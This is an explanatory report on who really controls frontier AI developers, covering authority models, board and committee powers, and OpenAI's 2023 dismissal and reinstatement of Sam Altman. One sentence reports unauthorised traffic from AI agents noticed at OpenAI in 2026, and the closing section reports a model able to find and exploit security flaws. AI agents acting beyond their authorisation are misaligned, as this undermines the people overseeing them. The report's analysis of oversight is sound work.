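# Board seats, outside oversight and operational control of AI developers

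## Formal authority and real authority over an AI developer

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current level of capability. Like other large companies, they have owners, a board of directors and executives, and some have added bodies meant to give people outside management a say over safety. How much influence those people have depends on a distinction that Aghion and Tirole drew in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overrule a decision, under a law, a company charter or a contract. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds the right. People with formal authority can quickly discover that they lack real authority. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive,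 Sam Altman, but he returned within days.

A third term, operational control, means direct command of the resources a developer runs on, such as its computers, staff and money.

### Who governs a frontier developer

Shareholders own the company, but their role is mostly limited to electing the directors and voting on fundamental changes such as a merger or a new charter. The board decides most other matters, including whom to hire or dismiss as chief executive and whether to approve the largest transactions. In a public benefit corporation, a for-profit form that both OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted, directors must also weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' interests.

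Boards do much of their work in committees, which each examine one subject (accounts, pay, safety) and either advise the full board or decide in its name. An investor or business partner may have a board observer, who reads the papers and hears the discussion but has no vote. A trust can have the right to appoint directors without having a financial stake in the company; Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the best-known case. Outside evaluators test models, usually on terms the developer sets. An embedded evaluator tests them from inside the company, with access close to an employee's. Regulators get their powers from statute, so the company cannot remove those powers.

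A seat is a guaranteed place on any governing or oversight body, with or without a vote. A veto is a right to stop a named decision without needing a majority.

On an organisation chart, authority runs down from the owners, but Aghion and Tirole treat it as commonplace that shareholders have limited control over the board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often approve their divisions' proposals with little scrutiny.

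### The operational levers

Directors, trustees and evaluators do not normally have a hand on the machinery. The people who do can act first and explain later.

| Lever | What its holder can do without asking anyone |
|---|---|
| Compute: the chips and data centres on which models train and run | Start, slow or halt a training run; switch off models that are running |
| Model weights: the numbers that make up a trained model | Run, alter or copy the model on any adequate hardware; publish it |
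| Deployment: putting a model to use, inside the company or for customers | Release a model, limit who may use it, withdraw it from the company's own servers |
| Security and monitoring | Grant and revoke access, read the logs, isolate a system, settle what everybody else gets to see |
| Staff | Hire, assign and dismiss; the employees, for their part, can refuse the work or leave |
| Money | Pay or withhold payment; fund the next data centre or decline to |

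Some of these levers work much faster than others. An investor who refuses to join the next funding round does not stop a model from being released this week, whereas a data centre operator can stop a training run in minutes. But cutting off compute stops a model only if it runs nowhere else. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can restart it, and once the developer has published the weights, no later order can recall them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) concludes that where nobody can reverse a decision, meaningful control exists only if somebody can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

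Monitoring does not stop anything by itself, but without it, people with the power to intervene do not know when to act. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. These engineers had full access, so a director who depended on their reports could hardly have known sooner.

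Operational control is also divided among different parties. A cloud supplier may own the data centre, and a chief executive who commands the staff still needs an engineer to carry out the order. A director is one step further removed, because the board's right over a release is a right to instruct somebody else to act.

### What the companies have put in writing

Formal oversight is patchy even in developers' own published policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies, the policies in which a developer sets out how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks. They scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with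 a median of 18% overall and 20% on governance alone. A company that copied the best existing provision on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, which suggests that the methods are available and most developers have not adopted them.

OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% for board-level oversight of risk. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, and at Naver the final decision lies with the board or its risk management committee. None of the other ten companies described a designated board risk committee. Anthropic scored 25% because its directors approve the policy and receive the risk reports. The other nine scored 10% or below. Only Anthropic described a clear oversight body outside the board, its Trust, for which it scored 75%.

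Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. They mostly left out anyone who could challenge the decision. Seven scored 0% on internal audit, and the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%. None committed to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. OpenAI made its leadership responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk, although the board could reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy had the final say on safeguards.

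These marks assess documents, so a company with sound habits scores badly if its policy is short, while one that promises much scores well even if it delivers little. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and that their benchmark is demanding for a young industry. They did the work at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third overall. Their marks for Anthropic are for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. Still, a right that appears in no document is hard to invoke, and for most of the twelve companies an outsider could not have said who was entitled to overrule management on a release.

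### Why the informed party tends to decide

Even a board that has the right to overrule management has to know when to use it. Aghion and Tirole built a small model of this problem, with a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, who works under her. They meant it to apply to a board and its management, among other pairs.

The principal and the agent face several possible projects that all look alike at the outset. For each party, at least one project is bad enough that neither would choose one without information, and doing nothing gives both a payoff of zero. The principal can investigate, and with probability *E* she learns what every project is worth. Otherwise she learns nothing. The agent also investigates and succeeds with probability *e*. The disutility of effort, *g*<sub>P</sub>(*E*) for the principal and *g*<sub>A</sub>(*e*) for the agent, rises at an increasing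 rate with the probability of success.

An informed principal picks the option she prefers. An uninformed principal approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because she gains from it on average and might do worse by choosing for herself. If neither has learned anything, nothing happens.

Let *B* be the principal's gain from her favourite project and *b* the agent's gain from his. When the agent's favourite goes ahead the principal can expect only α*B*, and when hers goes ahead he can expect only β*b*. The congruence parameters α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far the two sides want the same things; at α = 1 the agent's choice suits the principal perfectly. The expected payoffs are

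*u*<sub>P</sub> = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*<sub>P</sub>(*E*)

*u*<sub>A</sub> = *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*<sub>A</sub>(*e*)

In each line, the first term covers cases where the principal knows enough to choose, and the middle term covers cases where only the agent does.

If a board has *E* = 0.1 and management has *e* = 0.9, the board's own choice prevails in 10% of decisions. Management's proposal goes through in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and nothing is done in the remaining 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% because neither side knows enough. These numbers are invented, but the proportions may not be far off for part-time directors facing full-time executives. The board has the right to make every decision, but management holds real authority in about four out of five, without breaking rules or lying.

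The obvious remedy is a better-informed board. If *E* rises to 0.5 while management works as hard as before, the board's choice prevails in half of all decisions and management's in 45%. But management will probably not work as hard as before. An agent investigates up to the point where a little more effort costs as much as it brings in, which gives the condition

(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*<sub>A</sub>′(*e*)

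where the right-hand side is the cost of that little more effort. A finding is of use to him only when the principal has none of her own, so the more she checks, the less his work is worth to him. With a simple cost curve, *g*<sub>A</sub>(*e*) = *be*²/2, the condition reduces to *e* = 1 − *E*, and management's 0.9 drops to 0.5.

| | Board's choice | Management's choice | Nothing done | Board's gain if α = 0.5 | Board's gain if α = 0.9 |
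|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% | 0.505*B* | 0.829*B* |
| *E* = 0.5, *e* still 0.9 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.725*B* | 0.905*B* |
| *E* = 0.5, *e* falls to 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.625*B* | 0.725*B* |

The gains don't account for the resources the board spends on checking. When interests diverge (α = 0.5), the board benefits even after management reduces its effort. When they nearly coincide (α = 0.9), the board ends up worse off than when it knew almost nothing, because it has discouraged people who were mostly doing what it wanted. With these numbers, the board stops benefiting once α exceeds about 0.71. The case for close oversight therefore depends on distrust, and it gets stronger as the board's aims and management's move apart.

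This argument does not apply to all inspection. Aghion and Tirole distinguish their model from ordinary monitoring, where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion. In those cases, more checking simply improves behaviour. Enforcing a rule that no AI model ships without certain tests is ordinary monitoring. Whether to train a much larger model, and with what safeguards, is an open question of the kind they study, and there the discouragement caused by checking is a real drawback.

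Management can also partly control what the board learns. In a further version of the model, the agent has information that would make the principal's inquiries easier, and he gains by sharing it only if β is greater than *e*. A management that is informed nine times in ten would therefore help its board only if it valued the board's favourite project more than 90% as much as its own.

A shortage of time also weakens the board's control. Aghion and Tirole find that a principal is more likely to approve a decision after a cursory look when the decision is more urgent or when she has too many matters in her charge. They remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.

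An uninformed board still has some power, though. It acts as a rubber stamp in the model because the agent's proposal is assumed always to leave the principal some expected gain. If some projects would seriously harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows, with evidence she can verify herself, that his proposal is not one of them. A safety committee does something close to this when it demands test results before a release. This version of the model may be more useful for a developer whose mistakes could be very harmful.

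A board's authority also depends on whether it acts before a decision is carried out or after. Under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent acts without approval, and the principal can reverse the decision later but incurs a loss by doing so. The principal therefore reverses it only when the stakes exceed that loss. Withdrawing a model from the company's own servers would lose revenue and anger customers, which a determined board might accept. Once the weights are public, the release cannot be reversed, so a board that can only reverse decisions has no real authority over it.

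### When the other side can push back

Aghion and Tirole assume in their model that the agent obeys when the principal overrules a decision. This is reasonable for a division manager, but less safe when the people being overruled control the computers, staff and funds, because even a well-informed board with a clear right to overrule them may fail to get its way.

*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) distinguishes two kinds of power within a country. Political institutions assign *de jure* power, while a group has *de facto* power because of its wealth, weapons or ability to act together. In the model, an elite and the citizens compete in every period, and the stronger side chooses the current economic rules and the next period's political regime. Democracy adds a fixed amount to the citizens' power. The elite can spend to increase its own power,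 and it does so more readily than the citizens can because it is small and each member has much at stake. A reform that gives the citizens a legal advantage therefore gives the elite a reason to spend more. Under some conditions, the extra spending completely offsets the reform.

Their example is the American South, where former slaves gained freedom and the vote after the Civil War, yet the plantation economy kept its low wages and coerced labour for generations through limits on movement, disenfranchisement, intimidation and lynching. Democratisation did change economic policy in nineteenth-century Britain, and in the model, sufficiently strong democratic institutions can become permanent. But if the citizens' advantage grows somewhat without reaching that strength, the elite can respond with enough extra effort to become more dominant than before.

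This is only an analogy when applied to companies, though a suggestive one. A new safety committee changes who holds formal rights, but not who controls compute, staff and money. Executives who find the committee a nuisance can respond without changing the charter. They can lobby over who sits on it, classify a release as too minor to refer to it, or send it papers late. This reasoning suggests that a committee's rights are most at risk when they are strong enough to annoy executives but too weak to withstand their response.

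Often the people who will hold the power after a change have promised in advance to respect somebody else's influence. The difficulty of believing a promise that its maker will later have the power and a reason to break is the commitment problem. A simple condition captures it. If *G* is what the maker would gain by breaking the promise, *L* what it would lose if a penalty followed, and *p* the probability that the penalty does follow, the promise holds when

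*p* × *L* ≥ *G*

Suppose a buyer promises a company's old board a veto over certain products. If the buyer breaks the promise, it has a 50% chance of losing 100 in damages and goodwill, so its expected loss is 50. The buyer keeps the promise while the veto blocks profits of 20, but breaks it if the product turns out to be worth 80, even if the buyer's character has not changed. Transfers of authority also tend to reduce the expected loss. For example, the new owner may now appoint the people who would have complained, which lowers the chance of having to pay.

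*G* can be large for AI developers. Stelling and colleagues report that California's law on frontier models, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The two figures measure different things, but a fine of that size will not decide whether a developer on that scale delays a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out a related weakness in contracts, which bind developers least in the most important cases, because a developer facing a halt to years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work to another jurisdiction.

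Public promises that a company can change on its own are weaker still. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones, and in the February 2026 version it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It explained its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues count in its favour, and those reasons may have been good. But anyone who had relied on the commitment to pause could not hold the company to it.

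A promise holds only if someone other than its maker can impose a loss for breaking it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make outside supervision a condition of money, insurance and compute. They expect even this to bind only willing developers, and expect legislation to be needed for the rest. A party that can impose the loss itself is better placed than one that has to claim damages, because it can act without a court's agreement.

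### What counts as control

*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, uses a stricter definition of control than most. It requires that people and bodies an outsider could name are able, in practice, to notice that something is badly wrong, contest the decision, and block, halt or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to use this ability. Warning, auditing, publishing a report and recommending a halt do not meet the definition. Neither does a technically reliable off switch if nobody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide on its use.

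They also propose a test for any developer that claims somebody can stop it. The developer should name that person, give the date the arrangement took effect, supply a number that others can measure, and point to a stop that somebody has used or has tested under independent observation. If neither has happened, the developer should say so. They call a power without such a record "a claim, not a fact". They cite the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

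The paper is conceptual, and three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. The test may also miss an effective veto, because managers who expect a refusal do not bring the proposal. Aghion and Tirole raise this problem with counting how often a superior overrules her subordinates. They add that a patient superior may choose not to overrule on small matters because the loss of her subordinates' initiative would outweigh the benefit. Rosenbacke and colleagues meet part of the objection by accepting a drill in place of a real stop, and by giving more weight to how many decisions changed after a challenge than to how many stops there were. Even so, a record with few or no stops is weak evidence for or against real authority. The most informative cases are those in which the two sides wanted different things and one of them tried to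 insist.

The same questions apply to each seat, committee, trust or veto. What was its holder entitled to decide, and under which document? What could the holder see, and how much of that came through the people being overseen? Which of the developer's operations could the holder stop without anyone's help? What happened when the holder tried to stop them, or after authority over the company or the country passed to someone new?

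## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

Few overseers of a frontier AI developer have had stronger formal rights than OpenAI's directors had in November 2023. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and when it created a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money, it left the nonprofit's board in full control of that company. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive at any time. Investors elected no directors, their returns were capped, and the company advised them in its operating agreement to think of their money as something like a donation. The directors had a duty to pursue the nonprofit's mission rather than maximise profit. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most valuable work as well as people can) benefits humanity.

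David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in 2026 that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important task of a nonprofit board, and that the board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Schizer was a paid expert for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). However, OpenAI's own reviewers had already accepted in 2024 that the board was entitled to dismiss Altman.

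Musk's suit also produced most of the sworn evidence about the dismissal. He had co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and others had abandoned its charitable purpose. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026) reported. The jury did not decide whose account of November 2023 was right, and several witnesses had much money or reputation at stake.

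### Four votes out of six

The board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three independent directors, the smallest possible majority, voted to dismiss Altman.

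In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Several directors had left in quick succession, and the remaining members could not agree on replacements. Toner blamed Altman for much of the deadlock. In deposition testimony excerpted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), she said that he resisted adding an AI safety specialist and generally proposed people with a commercial start-up background.

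The four directors who dismissed Altman may have been about to lose the majority that let them do so. Toner testified that Altman and Brockman had tried in April 2023 to move D'Angelo off the board, for reasons she thought were a pretext. That autumn Altman wanted Toner to leave too, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic, and Sutskever admitted that he had at one point supported this. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted the day after the settlement, pointed out that her departure would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors.

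The board gave one public reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". In her deposition, McCauley accepted several incidents as factors in the dismissal, including that Altman had told the board a safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 when it had not approved them all. He had also failed to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the panel's review, and had not told the board before he released ChatGPT. She also said he had misreported her opinion on whether Toner should leave.

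Altman also allegedly said that GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review because the legal department had cleared it. The directors learned this from Sutskever, who had heard it from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he had never checked the claim with the lawyer concerned and did not know whether the model had gone through review. Murati has since been asked under oath whether Altman told her the truth about the legal clearance, and she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

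Toner has said that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. This is consistent with the many safety reviews on the list. The directors had concluded that they could not find out from Altman whether anyone had checked the models; they were not trying to stop a particular one. A board in that position can't do its job, whatever its charter allows. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had all the formal authority but a low chance of being informed. Toner said much the same to SRF in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, and added that she learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

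### Five days

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the directors told Murati that she would be interim chief executive. Around noon on Friday they dismissed Altman on a video call. They then removed Brockman from the board and asked him to stay at the company, but he resigned within hours. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did.

Staff and investors wanted to know what Altman had done, but the board would say little beyond what it had said in public. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance, finances, safety or security. This ruled out the explanations that might have persuaded employees. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were meanwhile telephoning staff and calling the dismissal an "evil coup". Altman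 has said that he first meant to accept the decision but that others persuaded him to fight. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes New Yorker reporting that describes a "government-in-exile" at Altman's house, with Altman on calls for more than twelve hours a day.

Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back. Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission, a remark that soon spread throughout the company and hurt her side. She later explained that she was responding to an "intimidation tactic" by a company lawyer, who had argued that the directors would breach their duties if the company collapsed. That argument was much weaker against OpenAI's board than it would have been against an ordinary one.

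Over the weekend, the directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles on Anthropic's side. Sutskever testified in a deposition that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". After the deposition became public, Toner denied this and also denied arranging the call with Anthropic, the Marketing AI Institute reported.

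Negotiations over Altman's return failed on Sunday. That night the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

On Monday, employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. About 500 people signed the first version, and 738 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, three days after voting for the dismissal. He said in his deposition that he had changed sides "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed".

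Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides reached an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither regained his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman also accepted an independent review of the events, including his own conduct.

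### Who held the levers

The staff decided the outcome more than anyone else did, because nobody could order 738 people to keep working. Sutskever admitted that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". The board could appoint a chief executive, but Murati turned against its decision within two days, and Bloomberg reported that Shear was also ready to leave unless the directors documented their reasons.

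The employees had money at stake as well as loyalty. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. To hire them, Microsoft would have had to match much of that wealth. Heath reports that Lightcap, in messages with Altman and Nadella during the crisis, estimated that paying staff for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. That is about twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had put into OpenAI since 2019. It is far from certain that Microsoft would have paid this or that nearly everyone would have moved, and the directors had to decide without knowing either.

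Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres. Semafor reported that weekend that much of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment was due in instalments, partly as computing credit. No testimony from the trial indicates that Microsoft threatened to cut OpenAI off, and doing so would have hurt Microsoft's own products. Exame's *Nadella chama conselho que demitiu Altman de 'cidade de amadores' em julgamento* (2026) reports that Nadella described the investment as a one-way door that had created a "massive dependency" on OpenAI. But because Microsoft had the compute and a licence to most of OpenAI's technology, it could credibly offer OpenAI's staff a place to continue the same work, which few other employers could have done.

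Other investors held the rest of the capital. Some of them looked into suing the directors, but they had few legal grounds because an agreement put the mission ahead of profit. They could still withhold money. Thrive had not completed its purchase of shares, and the directors had no other buyer.

Control of information was more divided. Before the dismissal, Altman and his executives controlled what the directors knew about the company. Afterwards, the directors' one clear source of leverage was that they knew why they had acted, but they hardly used it. Sutskever had given the independent directors a 52-page memo made largely of screenshots from Murati, sending it as a disappearing message for fear of leaks. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". Publishing the evidence would probably have exposed Murati, its main source,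 who was by then running the company.

### A weak position or a weak performance

Microsoft faults the board's performance. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the directors' wording "just didn't sort of suffice" for a company so closely tied to OpenAI, and that the whole affair was "amateur city, as far as I'm concerned", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*. Republic World's *'Amateur City'* reported that he repeatedly asked the directors for details and got no meaningful answer. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, whereas McCauley recalled that he "wanted to restore things to as they had been". Both accounts may be true, because Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's entire staff put pressure on the board even if nobody demanded Altman's return.

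Sutskever, himself a director, was nearly as critical. He called the process rushed and the directors inexperienced. His memo suggested colleagues who could confirm particular incidents, but he recalled no discussion with other directors about speaking to them. The board was poorly prepared, and some of its failures were avoidable. It had no successor committed to its decision, no account it was willing to publish and no understanding with OpenAI's main supplier.

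But the directors probably could not have prepared thoroughly without revealing their plan, because nearly everyone they needed to consult worked for Altman or did business with him. If he had heard of the plan, he would have needed to change only one of the four votes to block it. That was a good reason for secrecy before Friday, but it does not excuse the board's silence on Saturday and Sunday. Employees still knew almost nothing then, even though Altman already knew everything he needed to know.

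The board did have some power. In one afternoon it removed Altman, a co-founder, as chief executive and removed its own chair, and nobody could reverse these decisions without its consent. Even after Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were three of the four remaining directors. They could lawfully have kept Shear in charge and let the staff resign.

The directors had no threat that served their purpose. If they had held out and most of the staff had gone to Microsoft, the same people would have built much the same models on the same computers, under a board with ordinary duties to shareholders and no obligation to OpenAI's mission. The nonprofit would have kept its rights over a company with almost no staff. Toner may have been right that destroying OpenAI could in principle serve the mission, but that weekend it would mainly have moved the technology out of the nonprofit's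 control.

This evidence suggests that the board could dismiss Altman but could not keep him out once staff and Microsoft both opposed it. Better preparation might have kept the two from uniting. A prompt, specific account of the safety reviews could have kept the support of some researchers, and perhaps of Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence. But preparation would not have given the directors any compute or replaced the share sale, so even a well-run dismissal would have depended on others' cooperation.

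### What the board got, and for how long

The employees had demanded in their letter that every director resign, and Altman had wanted his seat back, but neither happened. The directors gave up three of their four seats, and in return they kept D'Angelo on the board, kept Altman and Brockman off it and secured an outside investigation. They could bargain for these terms because the settlement required their votes.

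The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

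The WilmerHale review confirmed the board's right to act but criticised how the board had used it. OpenAI did not release the full report, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale dealt with the incidents that McCauley later listed under oath. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, since Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and Taylor himself had mentioned his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Sutskever said he had no reason to question the independence of Taylor or Summers.

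In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the review. The same day, the new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat, less than four months after he had lost it. Altman said when the review ended that he should have handled his dispute with a former director "with more grace and care". Toner and McCauley responded to the summary by repeating that deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable in a chief executive. At the trial in 2026, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and he answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

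## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since the 2025 restructuring

In May 2024, about two months after Altman regained his board seat, OpenAI's new board set up a Safety and Security Committee. Four directors, including Altman, led the committee. According to OpenAI (2024), it could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman has since left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, two state attorneys general insisted on terms that confirmed the committee's right to halt the release of a model.

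The old board had the right to dismiss the chief executive but couldn't use it without risking the company. The committee has a narrower right, which its members can use in their routine work without provoking a mass resignation.

### The Foundation and the Group

The restructuring replaced investors' capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's initial stake in the Group at 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

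The Foundation controls the Group through a special class of shares, Class N, even though its 26% stake would not normally be enough. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the Group's directors. It can also remove them, although Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, describes this right as non-exclusive. The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create other shares that vote on directors.

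But the two boards have nearly the same members. At the time of the restructuring the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance". Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise the campaign, argued in *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era* that the overlap significantly undermines the power to hire and fire. Foundation directors who wanted to replace the Group's board would have to reject decisions they had made themselves, and most of them would be voting on their own seats.

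Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Its board tried to do so in November 2023 but failed. Another attempt is less likely since the restructuring, because the people who would have to make it also run the Group.

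### The attorneys general's terms

California and Delaware could bargain over OpenAI's restructuring because its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. They agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for about twenty commitments, and neither asked for a board seat. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the commitments made to California. OpenAI cannot end that agreement without the attorney general's written consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes over it.

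On safety and security issues, the Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The company lawyer's 2023 warning to the old board about breach of duty would be even harder to make about a safety decision under this charter.

Several other terms deal with information and resources:

- The committee's chair may attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees. He receives everything its directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about safety and security.
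- The Group must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- Within a year, the Foundation must have a second director who does not sit on the Group's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same requirement.
- The Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

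The attorneys general obtained few powers for themselves beyond a right to be informed. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the Group's mission or a material cut in its own Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal, but would presumably need a court order to block it.

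The committee itself has a similar weakness, because the Foundation's board, where Altman and other Group directors have most of the votes, could weaken it. The committee's authority comes from a resolution that board passed in September 2024, and the memorandum requires only advance notice to California of any material change to that authority.

### What the committee may decide

Under the memorandum, the committee oversees safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". The Foundation and the Group were to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions in this area. The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

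Those thresholds are in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses models against it and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders. The committee may refuse a model even if it passes every test. If the committee could only check that management had followed the framework, management would in effect set the limits of its own oversight.

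The committee's authority over training and testing is less clear. The memorandum mentions development, and a required safeguard could presumably be a condition on how OpenAI runs a test, but the only power to stop work that it spells out is over releases. The contract might settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published it. Nor has OpenAI explained what it counts as a safety and security issue, as Not For Private Gain (2026) complained in a longer report that September. Kolter takes a broad view, telling the Associated Press in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that his panel deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues". But if management can label a decision commercial, it can keep that decision away from the committee and outside the mission-only rule.

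### Two delays and GPT-6 Astra

The best evidence that the committee has real power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said that the committee's questions and requests for data before its final review had delayed a model on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback.

This is sworn evidence that somebody has used the power to stop, which few oversight bodies at AI developers can offer. By the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed, the committee can name the person and point to the stop. However, Kolter's quoted testimony does not identify the models, the dates or the length of the delays. A delay could have been a week's wait for a late test result, which might have suited management anyway. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee,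 or that it has not yet asked for anything they would be very reluctant to give.

The informal delays may be a better sign of the committee's influence, because they suggest that models were often delayed until the committee had the evidence it wanted.

GPT-6 Astra should have been a harder case. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability under the Preparedness Framework. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra was at that level and could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later.

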